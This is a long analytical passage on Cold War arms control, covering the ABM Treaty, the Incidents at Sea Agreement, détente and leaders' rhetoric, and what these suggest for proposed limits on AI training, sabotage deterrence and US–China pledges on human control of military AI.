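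The strongest evidence against the shared-learning account is that both governments left themselves free to deploy missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). These missiles make striking first more attractive, as the example with three warheads per missile showed, so two governments committed to stability should have been eager to ban them. A Wilson Center paper, *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations*, argues that SALT I spurred the arms race and led to a large build-up. Soviet leaders may also have wanted the ABM Treaty only because they expected to lose a race in missile defence. Maurer describes the evidence on their motives as limited and mixed.

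Still, the theory of stability probably influenced which bargain the two governments struck. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency accepted the theory and had wanted strict limits on defences from the start, so a worked-out proposal was ready when Laird lost hope in Congress. Nixon's difficulties in 1972 also can't explain why five later presidents stayed in the treaty. Officials could support it for different reasons, which was useful but also meant that some were waiting for a chance to leave.

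### Krasnoyarsk and Reagan's shield

In the summer of 1983 American satellites found a huge phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory, which the treaty prohibited for early-warning radars. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space and was therefore exempt. The United States rejected this explanation, and years of discussion in the consultative commission did not resolve the dispute.

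In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty and compared its size to an Egyptian pyramid. The Soviet government agreed to dismantle it. Most analysts have concluded that it was an early-warning radar, and that planners chose the prohibited site because building in the remote north-east would have cost much more. If so, the violation added little to Soviet defences. Satellites had detected the radar years before it could operate, as the treaty's negotiators intended. But photographs could not establish its purpose, and the Soviet government admitted the violation only under a leader who wanted better relations.

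President Reagan challenged the treaty more fundamentally on 23 March 1983, when he proposed research into a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme, officially the Strategic Defense Initiative, explored space-based lasers and interceptors, but Article V of the treaty banned developing and testing defences in space.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation of the treaty. Article II defined an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, so the administration argued that the ban covered only the technology of 1972. An agreed statement from that year dealt separately with systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, and required the parties to discuss limits if anyone created such systems. On this reading, the United States could develop and test a laser in space and would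 have to consult only before deploying it.

Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected this interpretation, and so did Senator Sam Nunn after studying the negotiating record. They read "currently" as introducing examples, which meant that Article V banned all space-based systems. Their reading is better, because a treaty of unlimited duration that allowed the testing of any new technology would have restrained very little, and because the Nixon administration had told the Senate that the ban was broad. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the older interpretation, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

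At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Gorbachev would agree to deep cuts in missiles only if the United States kept its missile defence research in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused and offered to share the finished shield with the Soviet Union. Sharing it could have answered the objection that a shield helps whoever strikes first, if both sides had received it at the same time. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share dairy machinery.

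### Withdrawal in 2002 and the end of New START

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Bush withdrew because he wanted a limited defence against smaller hostile states outside the treaty, such as North Korea, not because of any Soviet or Russian violation. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence research group CSBA, notes that this defence was more ambitious than the one President Clinton had favoured.

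Russian President Vladimir Putin called the American decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake but not a threat to Russia. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented several weapons meant to get around American defences and blamed the withdrawal for them.

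The treaty had also protected China, which never signed it. In 2002 China had about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland. The United States later deployed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. With the 70% success rate assumed above, these interceptors would let through only one or two of 20 single warheads. Russia could easily overwhelm them. China has since built hundreds more warheads. American defences are one plausible reason, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how important they were.

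Limits on offensive weapons lasted longer. New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, with inspections and regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving no treaty that limited either country's long-range forces. The promise in New START not to interfere with satellites checking its limits also lapsed. Each country can still count the other's silos from space, but it can no longer inspect missiles to check how many warheads they carry.

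A treaty can lapse without setting off an immediate arms race. When the SALT I freeze expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated, and they largely did.

### Limits on training or capability

Some researchers have proposed that governments cap the computing power used to train an AI system, or ban systems above a certain level of ability. Others have proposed threatening to sabotage a state's AI projects to deter it from seeking dominance through them. These proposals would require counting different things than the 1972 agreements did.

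| Arrangement | What it counts | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Launchers, interceptors and large radars | Either rival, mostly by satellite |
| SALT I freeze | Silos and submarine launch tubes | Either rival, mostly by satellite |
| Cap on training | Computation used in one training run | The company and whoever runs its data centre |
| Cap on capability | Results of tests on a model | The developer and any evaluators it admits |
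| Threat of sabotage | Signs that a rival is close to dominance | The other side's intelligence services, in part |

The amount of computation in a training run depends on how many chips a company uses, how fast they are and how long they run. A company can do the same amount with 100,000 chips in 100 days as with 50,000 of them in 200. Satellite photographs of a data centre therefore can't show whether its owner is obeying a cap on computation, even if analysts correctly guess how many chips are inside.

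Finke considers a cap on training computation agreed by the NATO countries and China, and points out that better training data and methods would still improve the systems. SALT I had the same gap, because it didn't limit warheads. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. After two years, a company could stay under an unchanged cap and train a system that would have required nine times as much computation at the start. To hold capability steady, the governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

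They would also have to decide when to relax it. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the ABM Treaty, specifies conditions for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is unrelated to whether AI has become safe. Waiting until safety researchers have solved the main problems would address safety, but companies would have a large financial interest in declaring those problems solved. Finke proposes a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions. This postpones the hardest decision, though by then the signatories might know more.

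Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far. A signatory might want to withdraw if a country outside the agreement started catching up, much as North Korea's missiles gave Bush a reason to leave the ABM Treaty. But a signatory that leaves may not have to build anything, because a cap on training would let companies keep their chips for running existing systems. They could switch many of those chips to a previously forbidden training run as soon as the cap stopped applying. The 1972 negotiators limited radars to prevent this kind of sudden breakout. An AI agreement with comparable protection would have to limit or monitor the chips themselves, which would cost companies much more than a cap on training alone.

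A cap on capability would target the danger more directly. Governments might, for instance, forbid systems that can break into well-defended networks without human help. But a developer can discover such an ability only after training the system, and its rival would have to trust the developer's tests. The ABM Treaty's limit on tests "in an ABM mode" avoided a similar problem because a missile defence needed flight tests that others could often watch. An AI developer, however, can test a system without outsiders noticing.

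Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a broader objection in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are so intertwined that inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for example with separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. The ABM Treaty's rule that early-warning radars had to face outward similarly made a permitted use look different from a forbidden one. Making military AI recognizable would do less to prevent loss of control, since a civilian system can escape its operators too.

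### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed another arrangement in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain dominance through AI if it could prevent this. A threatened state could secretly corrupt the rival's training run, attack the power supply of a data centre or, in the last resort, bomb the data centre. If each side expects this response, neither has much to gain from a rush for dominance. The three call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it already describes relations between the leading powers to some extent.

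Fujimoto and Benz compare the threat of sabotage to mutual assured destruction. But a nuclear power can wait until warheads have landed before it retaliates, whereas a government that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, on evidence that may be wrong. If a rival starts 20 ordinary large training runs a year, and intelligence analysts have an independent 5% chance of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Mistaken sabotage might be tolerable if it only delays a project, but bombing a data centre could start a war.

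The threat would also need a threshold that both sides understand. No measure comparable to a warhead count or radar limit marks the point at which an advanced AI project becomes a bid for dominance, and a government could honestly believe it was below the threshold while its rival prepared to attack. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, even false ones. He also notes that a victim might be unable to establish who carried out a covert attack.

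In his chapter, James Fearon doubts that AI will allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-protected nuclear power or a perfect defence against its missiles, partly because nobody could realistically test either. If leaders accepted this, they would have less reason to sabotage a rival's AI project, since their nuclear forces would still protect them. But those forces wouldn't protect them from an AI system that its own makers could not control, so a government that feared this might still consider sabotage, even against a rival that wanted no advantage.

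Deterrence by sabotage works only while data centres remain vulnerable, just as nuclear deterrence required cities to remain vulnerable. Burying a data centre, scattering its chips or cutting its outside connections would therefore act like a missile shield. Mueller lists hardening and concealment among the ways to discourage an attack. By the logic of *Superintelligence Strategy*, enough of either would let one side race for dominance without fear of being stopped, and the other side might strike while it still could. A treaty modelled on the 1972 treaty would have to limit such protection. But the same measures also protect against theft and all kinds of sabotage, and some help to contain a dangerous AI system.

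## The rules of conduct agreed under détente, and why détente failed

The ABM Treaty was one of nearly a dozen agreements that American and Soviet officials signed at the Moscow summit of May 1972. Several of the others dealt only with how the two sides should behave, not with limiting weapons. The Incidents at Sea Agreement barred naval officers from certain actions near the other side's ships. In the Basic Principles of Relations, the two sides promised restraint all over the world. Relations collapsed before the end of the decade. The navies kept meeting every year to discuss their rules, but by then the two sides mostly used the Basic Principles to accuse each other.

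### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The two governments had already made a narrow agreement the year before, on 30 September 1971. Each promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its own nuclear weapons, and to tell the other immediately about certain events if they could create a risk of nuclear war. These included an accident that might detonate a warhead, unidentified objects on a missile warning screen, and signs of interference with a warning system. Each also had to give notice before testing a missile that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other country.

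The notices of missile tests were easy to check, because the other side would see the launch. Under the remaining duties, each government decided for itself whether an event was dangerous enough to report. When American computers displayed a false attack in November 1979, Washington sent no notice. American officials could argue that no risk of war had arisen, because they had recognized the error within minutes. Brezhnev's letter of complaint suggests that he thought there had been a risk.

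### What ships and aircraft had to do

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and its ships began to follow American ones closely. Captains on both sides steered at each other to see who would turn away, and hulls sometimes scraped. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the American aircraft carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the sea, killing its crew, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Soviet officials apparently feared that their own inexperienced officers might rashly start a clash between the superpowers, according to McKinney (2019) in *Incidents at Sea*, a review of the naval historian David Winkler's book.

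Naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. In the main dispute, the Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft, while the Americans wanted general rules of good seamanship. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that both sides could return to the question later, and it was still unresolved 45 years afterwards, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. The Americans insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines.

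Under the agreement, ships had to stay well clear of each other and could not disrupt the other side's formations or aircraft landings. A ship on surveillance had to keep far enough away to avoid collision, and could not embarrass or endanger the ship it was watching. Crews could not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*). They also could not shine searchlights onto the other ship's bridge. Pilots could not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. Each navy would normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. In 1973 the two governments extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

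The ban on mock attacks addressed the most dangerous practice, because a captain with a missile launcher pointed at his ship has very little time to decide whether the other crew intends to fire.

Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both navies met once a year to review them. Winkler considers both provisions essential to the agreement's survival. A diplomat who receives a complaint usually has to defend his country's conduct, but an admiral can agree that a captain behaved badly and tell him to stop.

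### Whether there were fewer incidents

Pedrozo, citing an article by a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. These figures are hard to reconcile with Winkler's list, which, according to a Naval Historical Foundation *Book Review* (2018), has over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 involving the American navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navy. At 40 a year, the Soviet and American navies alone would have passed 300 in less than eight years, so the two counts must use different definitions.

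The number of incidents might also have fallen without the agreement, because the American war in Vietnam, which had brought the two navies close together, was ending. McKinney points out that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, so we know little about how often Soviet officers thought the Americans were at fault.

Better evidence comes from the periods when contact increased again. *Cold War at sea*, Winkler's doctoral dissertation, finds that later changes in American policy and strategy brought the ships together more often, but that both sides still behaved correctly, with small exceptions. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, had no reason to flatter Moscow, but he told reporters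 in 1983 that the agreement had worked very well. He said that a pattern of Soviet harassment stopped when the Americans raised it at the yearly meeting. The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

The agreement covered only the high seas, and it did not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 two American warships asserted a right of passage by sailing through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, and Soviet warships rammed both. At that summer's review of the agreement, a Soviet admiral called such voyages needlessly provocative. The senior American present, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that his government back off. In September 1989 the Soviet Union accepted that warships may pass through territorial waters without permission. Pedrozo presents this as a change in the Soviet position,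 while McKinney sees a trade, because the United States also accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate the right provocatively.

### Promises of restraint everywhere

On 29 May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles, a declaration of twelve principles. The two countries agreed to base their relations on "peaceful coexistence" and to try to prevent situations that could dangerously worsen relations. They also recognized that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with these aims. In the eleventh principle of *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, both gave up any claim to special rights in world affairs. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the Soviet Union drafted the declaration and the Americans accepted it almost unchanged, although it concealed the central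 conflicts in the rivalry.

Soviet leaders saw American recognition of them as equals as the main achievement. In Soviet doctrine, peaceful coexistence meant avoiding war between communist and capitalist states while continuing the ideological struggle and supporting revolutionary movements in Africa and Asia, and Brezhnev said so publicly. American officials stressed the clause on unilateral advantage, which they treated as a promise not to exploit local conflicts. Neither side was obviously misreading the text, because it did not specify which kinds of help to a friendly government or movement were acceptable.

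The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed in June 1973, had the same weakness. Soviet negotiators first wanted the two countries to promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. NATO relied on the threat of using them against an invading Soviet army, so Kissinger spent about a year broadening the proposal. In the final text, reproduced in Alpha History's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (1973)*, each side agreed to refrain from threatening or using force against the other, its allies or any other country "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security". If a risk of nuclear war arose, they would "immediately enter into urgent consultations".

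Washington could read this as protecting its allies and China from Soviet threats, while Moscow could read it as an agreement that the two strongest powers would manage crises together, which was what Chinese leaders feared.

### From the 1973 war to Afghanistan

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel less than four months later. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and flown out the families of Soviet personnel, but had not warned Washington. American critics called this a breach of the new agreement. Brezhnev could answer that he had told Nixon in June that war was likely without a settlement. The two governments did consult, and Kissinger flew to Moscow to arrange a ceasefire. But when Brezhnev threatened to send troops alone, the United States raised its nuclear alert level before answering him. Kissinger then negotiated between Egypt and Israel largely without the Soviets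 and drew Egypt towards the American side, which looked to Soviet leaders very much like seeking unilateral advantage.

Congress then weakened détente further by restricting trade. The Nixon administration had promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs, and the seventh of the Basic Principles called trade an important and necessary part of better relations. Mainly out of concern for Soviet Jews, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik sponsored an amendment that withheld normal tariffs and government credits from communist countries that restricted emigration. The amendment became law on 3 January 1975, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Détente Texts*, and within two weeks Moscow had rejected the trade agreement. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973, but only about 13,000 left in 1975. The amendment was probably not the only cause of changes in emigration,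 since the fall began before it passed and emigration reached a new high in 1979 with the law still in force.

Three movements fought for power in Angola as Portugal gave up the colony in 1975. The United States secretly funded two of them, and South Africa sent troops to help them. The Soviet Union armed the third, and Cuba sent tens of thousands of soldiers to support it, apparently without asking Moscow first. Congress stopped the American funding, and the Soviet-backed movement won. Many Americans took this as proof that Moscow was using détente as cover for expansion, while the Soviets pointed out that the other side had foreign help too.

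The Soviet Union had a better case in the Horn of Africa. Somalia, which it had armed, invaded Ethiopia in 1977. Moscow changed sides and flew in weapons, and Cuban troops helped Ethiopia drive the Somalis out. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, thought a weak American response would encourage further interventions. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance considered the conflict a local war that should not endanger the talks on long-range missiles. Carter tried to satisfy both men. In a speech at Annapolis in June 1978, he invited the Soviet Union to choose between confrontation and cooperation. According to Horelick's CIA memorandum, *Soviet-U.S. Bilateral Agreements*, a Pravda commentary expressed distress that the speech left out two of the agreements signed since 1971.

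In Europe, the Soviet Union began replacing old medium-range missiles with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. The SALT agreements didn't cover it. Soviet planners could describe it as routine modernization and as an answer to British and French nuclear weapons, but West Germans saw a new threat aimed at them. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Two weeks later Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

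By that December, Moscow had little left to gain from détente. The two countries had never established normal trade, the Senate was unlikely to approve SALT II, and NATO had just approved its new missiles. Soviet leaders ordered the invasion mainly because they feared losing a communist government on their border. The state of détente does not excuse their decision, but it helps explain why the likely American reaction did not stop them.

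More precise rules might have prevented some of the quarrels. A Soviet captain knew he must not aim a gun at an American ship, but it was unclear whether sending weapons to Angola broke the Basic Principles. But neither government would have signed a clear ban on arming its friends in Africa, because both wanted to keep doing it. The navies could agree on detailed rules partly because neither gained much from dangerous manoeuvres.

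### The dispute over linkage

In 1969 Nixon and Kissinger adopted linkage, which makes progress on one issue depend on the rival's conduct on another. They argued that Soviet leaders should not benefit from trade and arms agreements while stirring up conflict elsewhere. Kissinger also thought the issues were connected whether a president liked it or not, because voters and senators would not support treaties with a government that seemed to be attacking American interests. The failure to ratify SALT II supports him on this point.

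He was less consistent in practice. The United States signed SALT I while Soviet weapons were reaching North Vietnam. He opposed the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which linked trade to the way Moscow treated its own citizens. By early 1976, with Cuban troops in Angola, he was arguing that arms limits were not a favour to be withdrawn whenever relations soured. Brezhnev had faced the same choice in May 1972, when Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before the Moscow summit, and had gone ahead with the summit.

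The Palme Commission, on which Vance later served, made avoiding linkage its sixth principle. The Commission's argument against linkage is strongest for agreements that protect both sides. Suppose an arms limit is worth 4 to each government, and intervening in a distant war is worth 2 to Moscow. If Washington threatens to suspend the limit, Moscow should stay out only if it thinks Washington is more than 50% likely to follow through. It has reason to doubt this, because Washington would also lose 4. A threat to withdraw a trade credit worth 4 to Moscow and only 1 to Washington is more believable. But once Moscow has intervened, carrying out either threat hurts both sides, and it helps only if it changes later behaviour.

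In April 1980, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations of the Incidents at Sea Agreement around the American ship *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The next yearly review was due in Moscow in May, less than five months after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the head of the American navy considered postponing it. A Pentagon legal adviser argued that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that postponing it might let the Soviets claim that the United States had broken the agreement. The Americans went, but they refused the usual lavish social programme outside Moscow. Their annoyed hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Winkler (2022) describes the episode in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

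This was a sensible compromise. It showed displeasure by withholding something of little value and kept the part that made both navies safer.

| Agreement | What happened after December 1979 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Stayed in force |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Navies kept holding yearly reviews |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Stayed in force until the American withdrawal in 2002 |
| Basic Principles, 1972 | Neither side cancelled them, but they restrained little |
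| Prevention of nuclear war, 1973 | Stayed in force, with little visible effect |
| SALT II, 1979 | Never ratified, but both sides largely kept to its limits until 1986 |

The agreements that kept working dealt with conduct or weapons that each side could observe, and gave both sides a continuing benefit. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also had supporters inside the Soviet armed forces. Pedrozo notes that it gave the Soviet navy prestige and a relationship with its American counterpart that the Soviet army did not have. As relations worsened, the agreement became the only direct contact between the two militaries, and officers used its meetings to raise other concerns. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists similar agreements that Greece and Portugal later signed with Moscow, and one that Turkey signed with Russia.

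Survival alone is a modest achievement, though. An agreement can last because it asks for little, and none of these prevented the larger breakdown.

### American and Chinese forces at sea

The United States and China signed their own maritime safety agreement in January 1998. It provides for regular consultations but contains no rules for ships comparable to those of 1972. The two militaries added non-binding rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015. Officers reviewed these rules in Hawaii in May 2026 and again in Shanghai that November, where they also agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times.

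These meetings have been less durable than the Soviet-American ones. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled them to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. American officials considered a similar step with the Soviet-American meetings in 1980 but decided against it.

Pedrozo, a retired American naval officer who worked on the 1998 negotiations, argued in 2012 that copying the Soviet agreement would be a mistake. One of his reasons was that a formal agreement would wrongly treat the Chinese navy as an equal. That reason is weaker now, because China had no aircraft carrier in service at the time and today has three, along with more warships than the United States.

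His other objections are stronger. Both superpowers wanted to sail freely near foreign coasts, while China claims a right to restrict military surveillance up to 200 nautical miles from its own. Chinese officers may therefore see an interception that American officers call dangerous as a proper response to an intrusion. Rules between navies also don't bind fishing boats and other civilian ships. When Chinese vessels obstructed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in 2009, the most dangerous maneuver was by two commercial cargo ships, which stopped in front of it and forced it to make an emergency stop.

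Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* argues that the Soviet agreement reduced the number and severity of deliberate incidents, though it didn't prevent them all. McKinney suggests a bargain like that of 1989, in which China would openly recognize some American rights and the United States would quietly exercise them less provocatively. This would at least address the legal dispute, but it would be harder to arrange than in 1989, when Gorbachev wanted good relations with Washington and was already retreating elsewhere.

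### Human control of military AI

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). The pledge took a year of difficult diplomacy, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research group CNAS. CNAS wanted experts from both countries to work out what the pledge would mean in practice.

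The pledge covers only one decision and doesn't say how much a human must do. Suppose an AI warning system reports an attack and recommends a reply, and a president with six minutes to decide approves the reply. A human has made the decision, but may have had no way to check the report.

The wider understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is vaguer still. Bessent described it to CNBC as an agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using Trump's term for AI. In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a human to be involved even when a drone selects a single target, while the second might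 let a general approve an offensive and leave every later choice to machines.

Neither government released a written text of the understanding that could settle this. China's account was also more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi's appeal to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Those words do not mention military decisions, and China's official account of the September summit had already said almost the same thing. Beijing may have accepted more in private, but it made no clear new commitment in public. The leaders could put an agreement in writing when they wanted to, since Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration on the same day that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)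 reports. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

So far the two governments have avoided linking their understanding to their competition over AI. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent insisted that the two were unrelated. Keeping them separate may be easy as long as the understanding requires nothing specific of either side.

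Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. Such limits would be hard to verify. An American crew could photograph a Soviet ship aiming its guns, but nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. CNAS acknowledges that China has a poor record of keeping some earlier promises, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity.

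Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft would be easier to check, because their behaviour is visible. CNAS asks what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's. The 1972 agreement relied on captains to judge what was embarrassing or dangerous, and software would probably need something more exact, such as the minimum distances the Soviets once wanted. The United States might accept a fixed distance between two vessels, but it would be much less willing to accept one measured from China's coast, which Pedrozo expected Beijing to demand to push American surveillance away.

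## How leaders spoke of an enemy and a common danger at once

In the Basic Principles of 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to base relations on "peaceful coexistence". Nikita Khrushchev had explained the phrase to American readers thirteen years earlier in the journal Foreign Affairs. He wanted communism to defeat capitalism without a war that would destroy both countries, so he had to explain how a government could pursue both aims. American presidents had a similar problem when they asked voters to pay for missiles aimed at the Soviet Union and then to support a treaty with it.

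### Competition without war

In *On peaceful coexistence* (1959), Khrushchev compared hostile states to neighbours who dislike each other but can't move away. In the age of the hydrogen bomb, he wrote, they could either coexist or fight the most destructive war in history. Coexistence meant not using war to settle disputes and not interfering in other countries' affairs. The two systems would still compete to give people a better life, and he was sure communism would win.

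Vice-President Nixon had recently asked how Soviet leaders could want peace with capitalist countries when posters in their factories called for the speediest victory of communism. Khrushchev replied that Nixon was confusing the struggle between ideas with relations between states. He argued that capitalism would give way to communism just as feudalism had given way to capitalism, so the Soviet Union had no need to export revolution.

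A leader has little reason to risk a war as long as he expects to win without one. Khrushchev predicted that the socialist countries would soon account for more than half of the world's output. But by the 1970s the Soviet economy was slowing, and it began to look as if the Soviet Union would gradually lose a peaceful competition.

Khrushchev's account also left out a good deal. He wrote that the Soviet Union had closed its bases in other countries, although it had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and still kept troops there, in Poland and in East Germany. A memorandum to the director of the CIA, *Comments on Khrushchev's Article in Foreign Affairs* (1959), called the article an almost classic "double track" approach, because Khrushchev ignored what communist parties were doing abroad. The American diplomat George Kennan replied in the same journal with *Peaceful Coexistence* (1960),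 which accused Soviet leaders of insincerity.

Brezhnev was more candid with fellow communists. In February 1976, as the Soviet-backed movement was winning in Angola, he told a party congress that détente concerned relations between states and could not abolish "the laws of the class struggle". He was partly answering radicals who accused Moscow of helping capitalism survive. He added that Soviet leaders made no secret of seeing détente as a way to create better conditions for building communism. American critics of détente could take this as an admission of bad faith, but Brezhnev was also assuring his own side that peace with the enemy was not surrender. American presidents had to reassure their supporters in the same way.

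### A hostile government and a blameless people

Kennedy gave his *American University Commencement Address* (1963) on 10 June, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He called communism "profoundly repugnant" and said the Communist drive to impose it on others caused most of the world's tension. He also said that no government was so evil that its people had no virtue. He praised Russian achievements in science and space and recalled that the Soviet Union had lost at least 20 million people in the Second World War. He said the physical damage was equivalent to the destruction of the United States east of Chicago.

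This gave Americans an explanation for Soviet behaviour other than a wish to conquer them. Kennedy also quoted a Soviet text on military strategy that accused the United States of preparing a preventive war. He called the claim baseless, then warned Americans not to form an equally distorted view of the Soviet Union.

A president who distinguishes a government from its people can condemn the government and still make peace for the people's sake. But the government may take the distinction as a call for revolt. In 1959 Khrushchev complained about a resolution in which Congress called for the liberation of countries under communist rule, and insisted that nobody could turn the Soviet people against the party.

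President Reagan used the same device in January 1984. He imagined a Russian couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally. With no language barrier, they would talk about their children and jobs, and would prove that "people don't make wars". The scene is charming, but only the two governments could sign a treaty.

Kennedy said that even the most hostile nations could be relied on to keep treaties that were in their own interest, and only those. A listener could accept this while thinking the worst of Soviet leaders, because it required no goodwill from them. Kennedy also admitted that no treaty could give absolute security against cheating, but argued that a good one would be much less risky than an uncontrolled arms race.

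He then promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. This required little of him at first, because the Americans had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November, but it gave Khrushchev a commitment to match. Kennedy also announced that talks on a test ban would begin in Moscow. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty. It allowed underground tests, so it fell short of the complete ban Kennedy had wanted.

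### Restraint as a sign of strength

A president who proposes limits on weapons may look weak. Kennedy answered that "we can seek a relaxation of tensions without relaxing our guard", and that the United States did not need threats to prove it was resolute. Reagan went further and described American strength as the reason the two sides could negotiate at all.

On 8 March 1983, Reagan asked a convention of evangelical Christians in Florida to oppose a nuclear freeze, a popular proposal for both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals. In the *"Evil Empire" Speech* (1983), he called the Soviet leaders "the focus of evil in the modern world". He told his audience not to dismiss the arms race as "a giant misunderstanding", which is close to how the theory of the security dilemma explains it. He also approvingly retold a story about a father who would rather see his young daughters die believing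 in God than grow up under communism. Taken literally, the story contradicts the idea of a common danger, because it treats Soviet rule as worse than death. Yet in the same speech he promised to seek an understanding with Soviet leaders, repeated his offer to halve long-range missiles, and hoped that negotiation would one day eliminate nuclear weapons.

Two weeks later Reagan announced his missile shield on television. According to the introduction to a reprint, *The Star Wars Speech*, 80 percent of the address was about rearming against the Soviet threat. Congress was deciding on his $274 billion defence budget, and Time's *Reagan for the Defense* described him as balancing "two competing messages", rearmament and peaceful intent. The full text, the Los Angeles Times' *Address on Defense and National Security*, includes his presentation of aerial photographs of Soviet equipment in Cuba and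 Nicaragua. He also said the Soviet Union had 1,300 medium-range warheads and the United States had none, a count that left out British and French weapons and American bombers.

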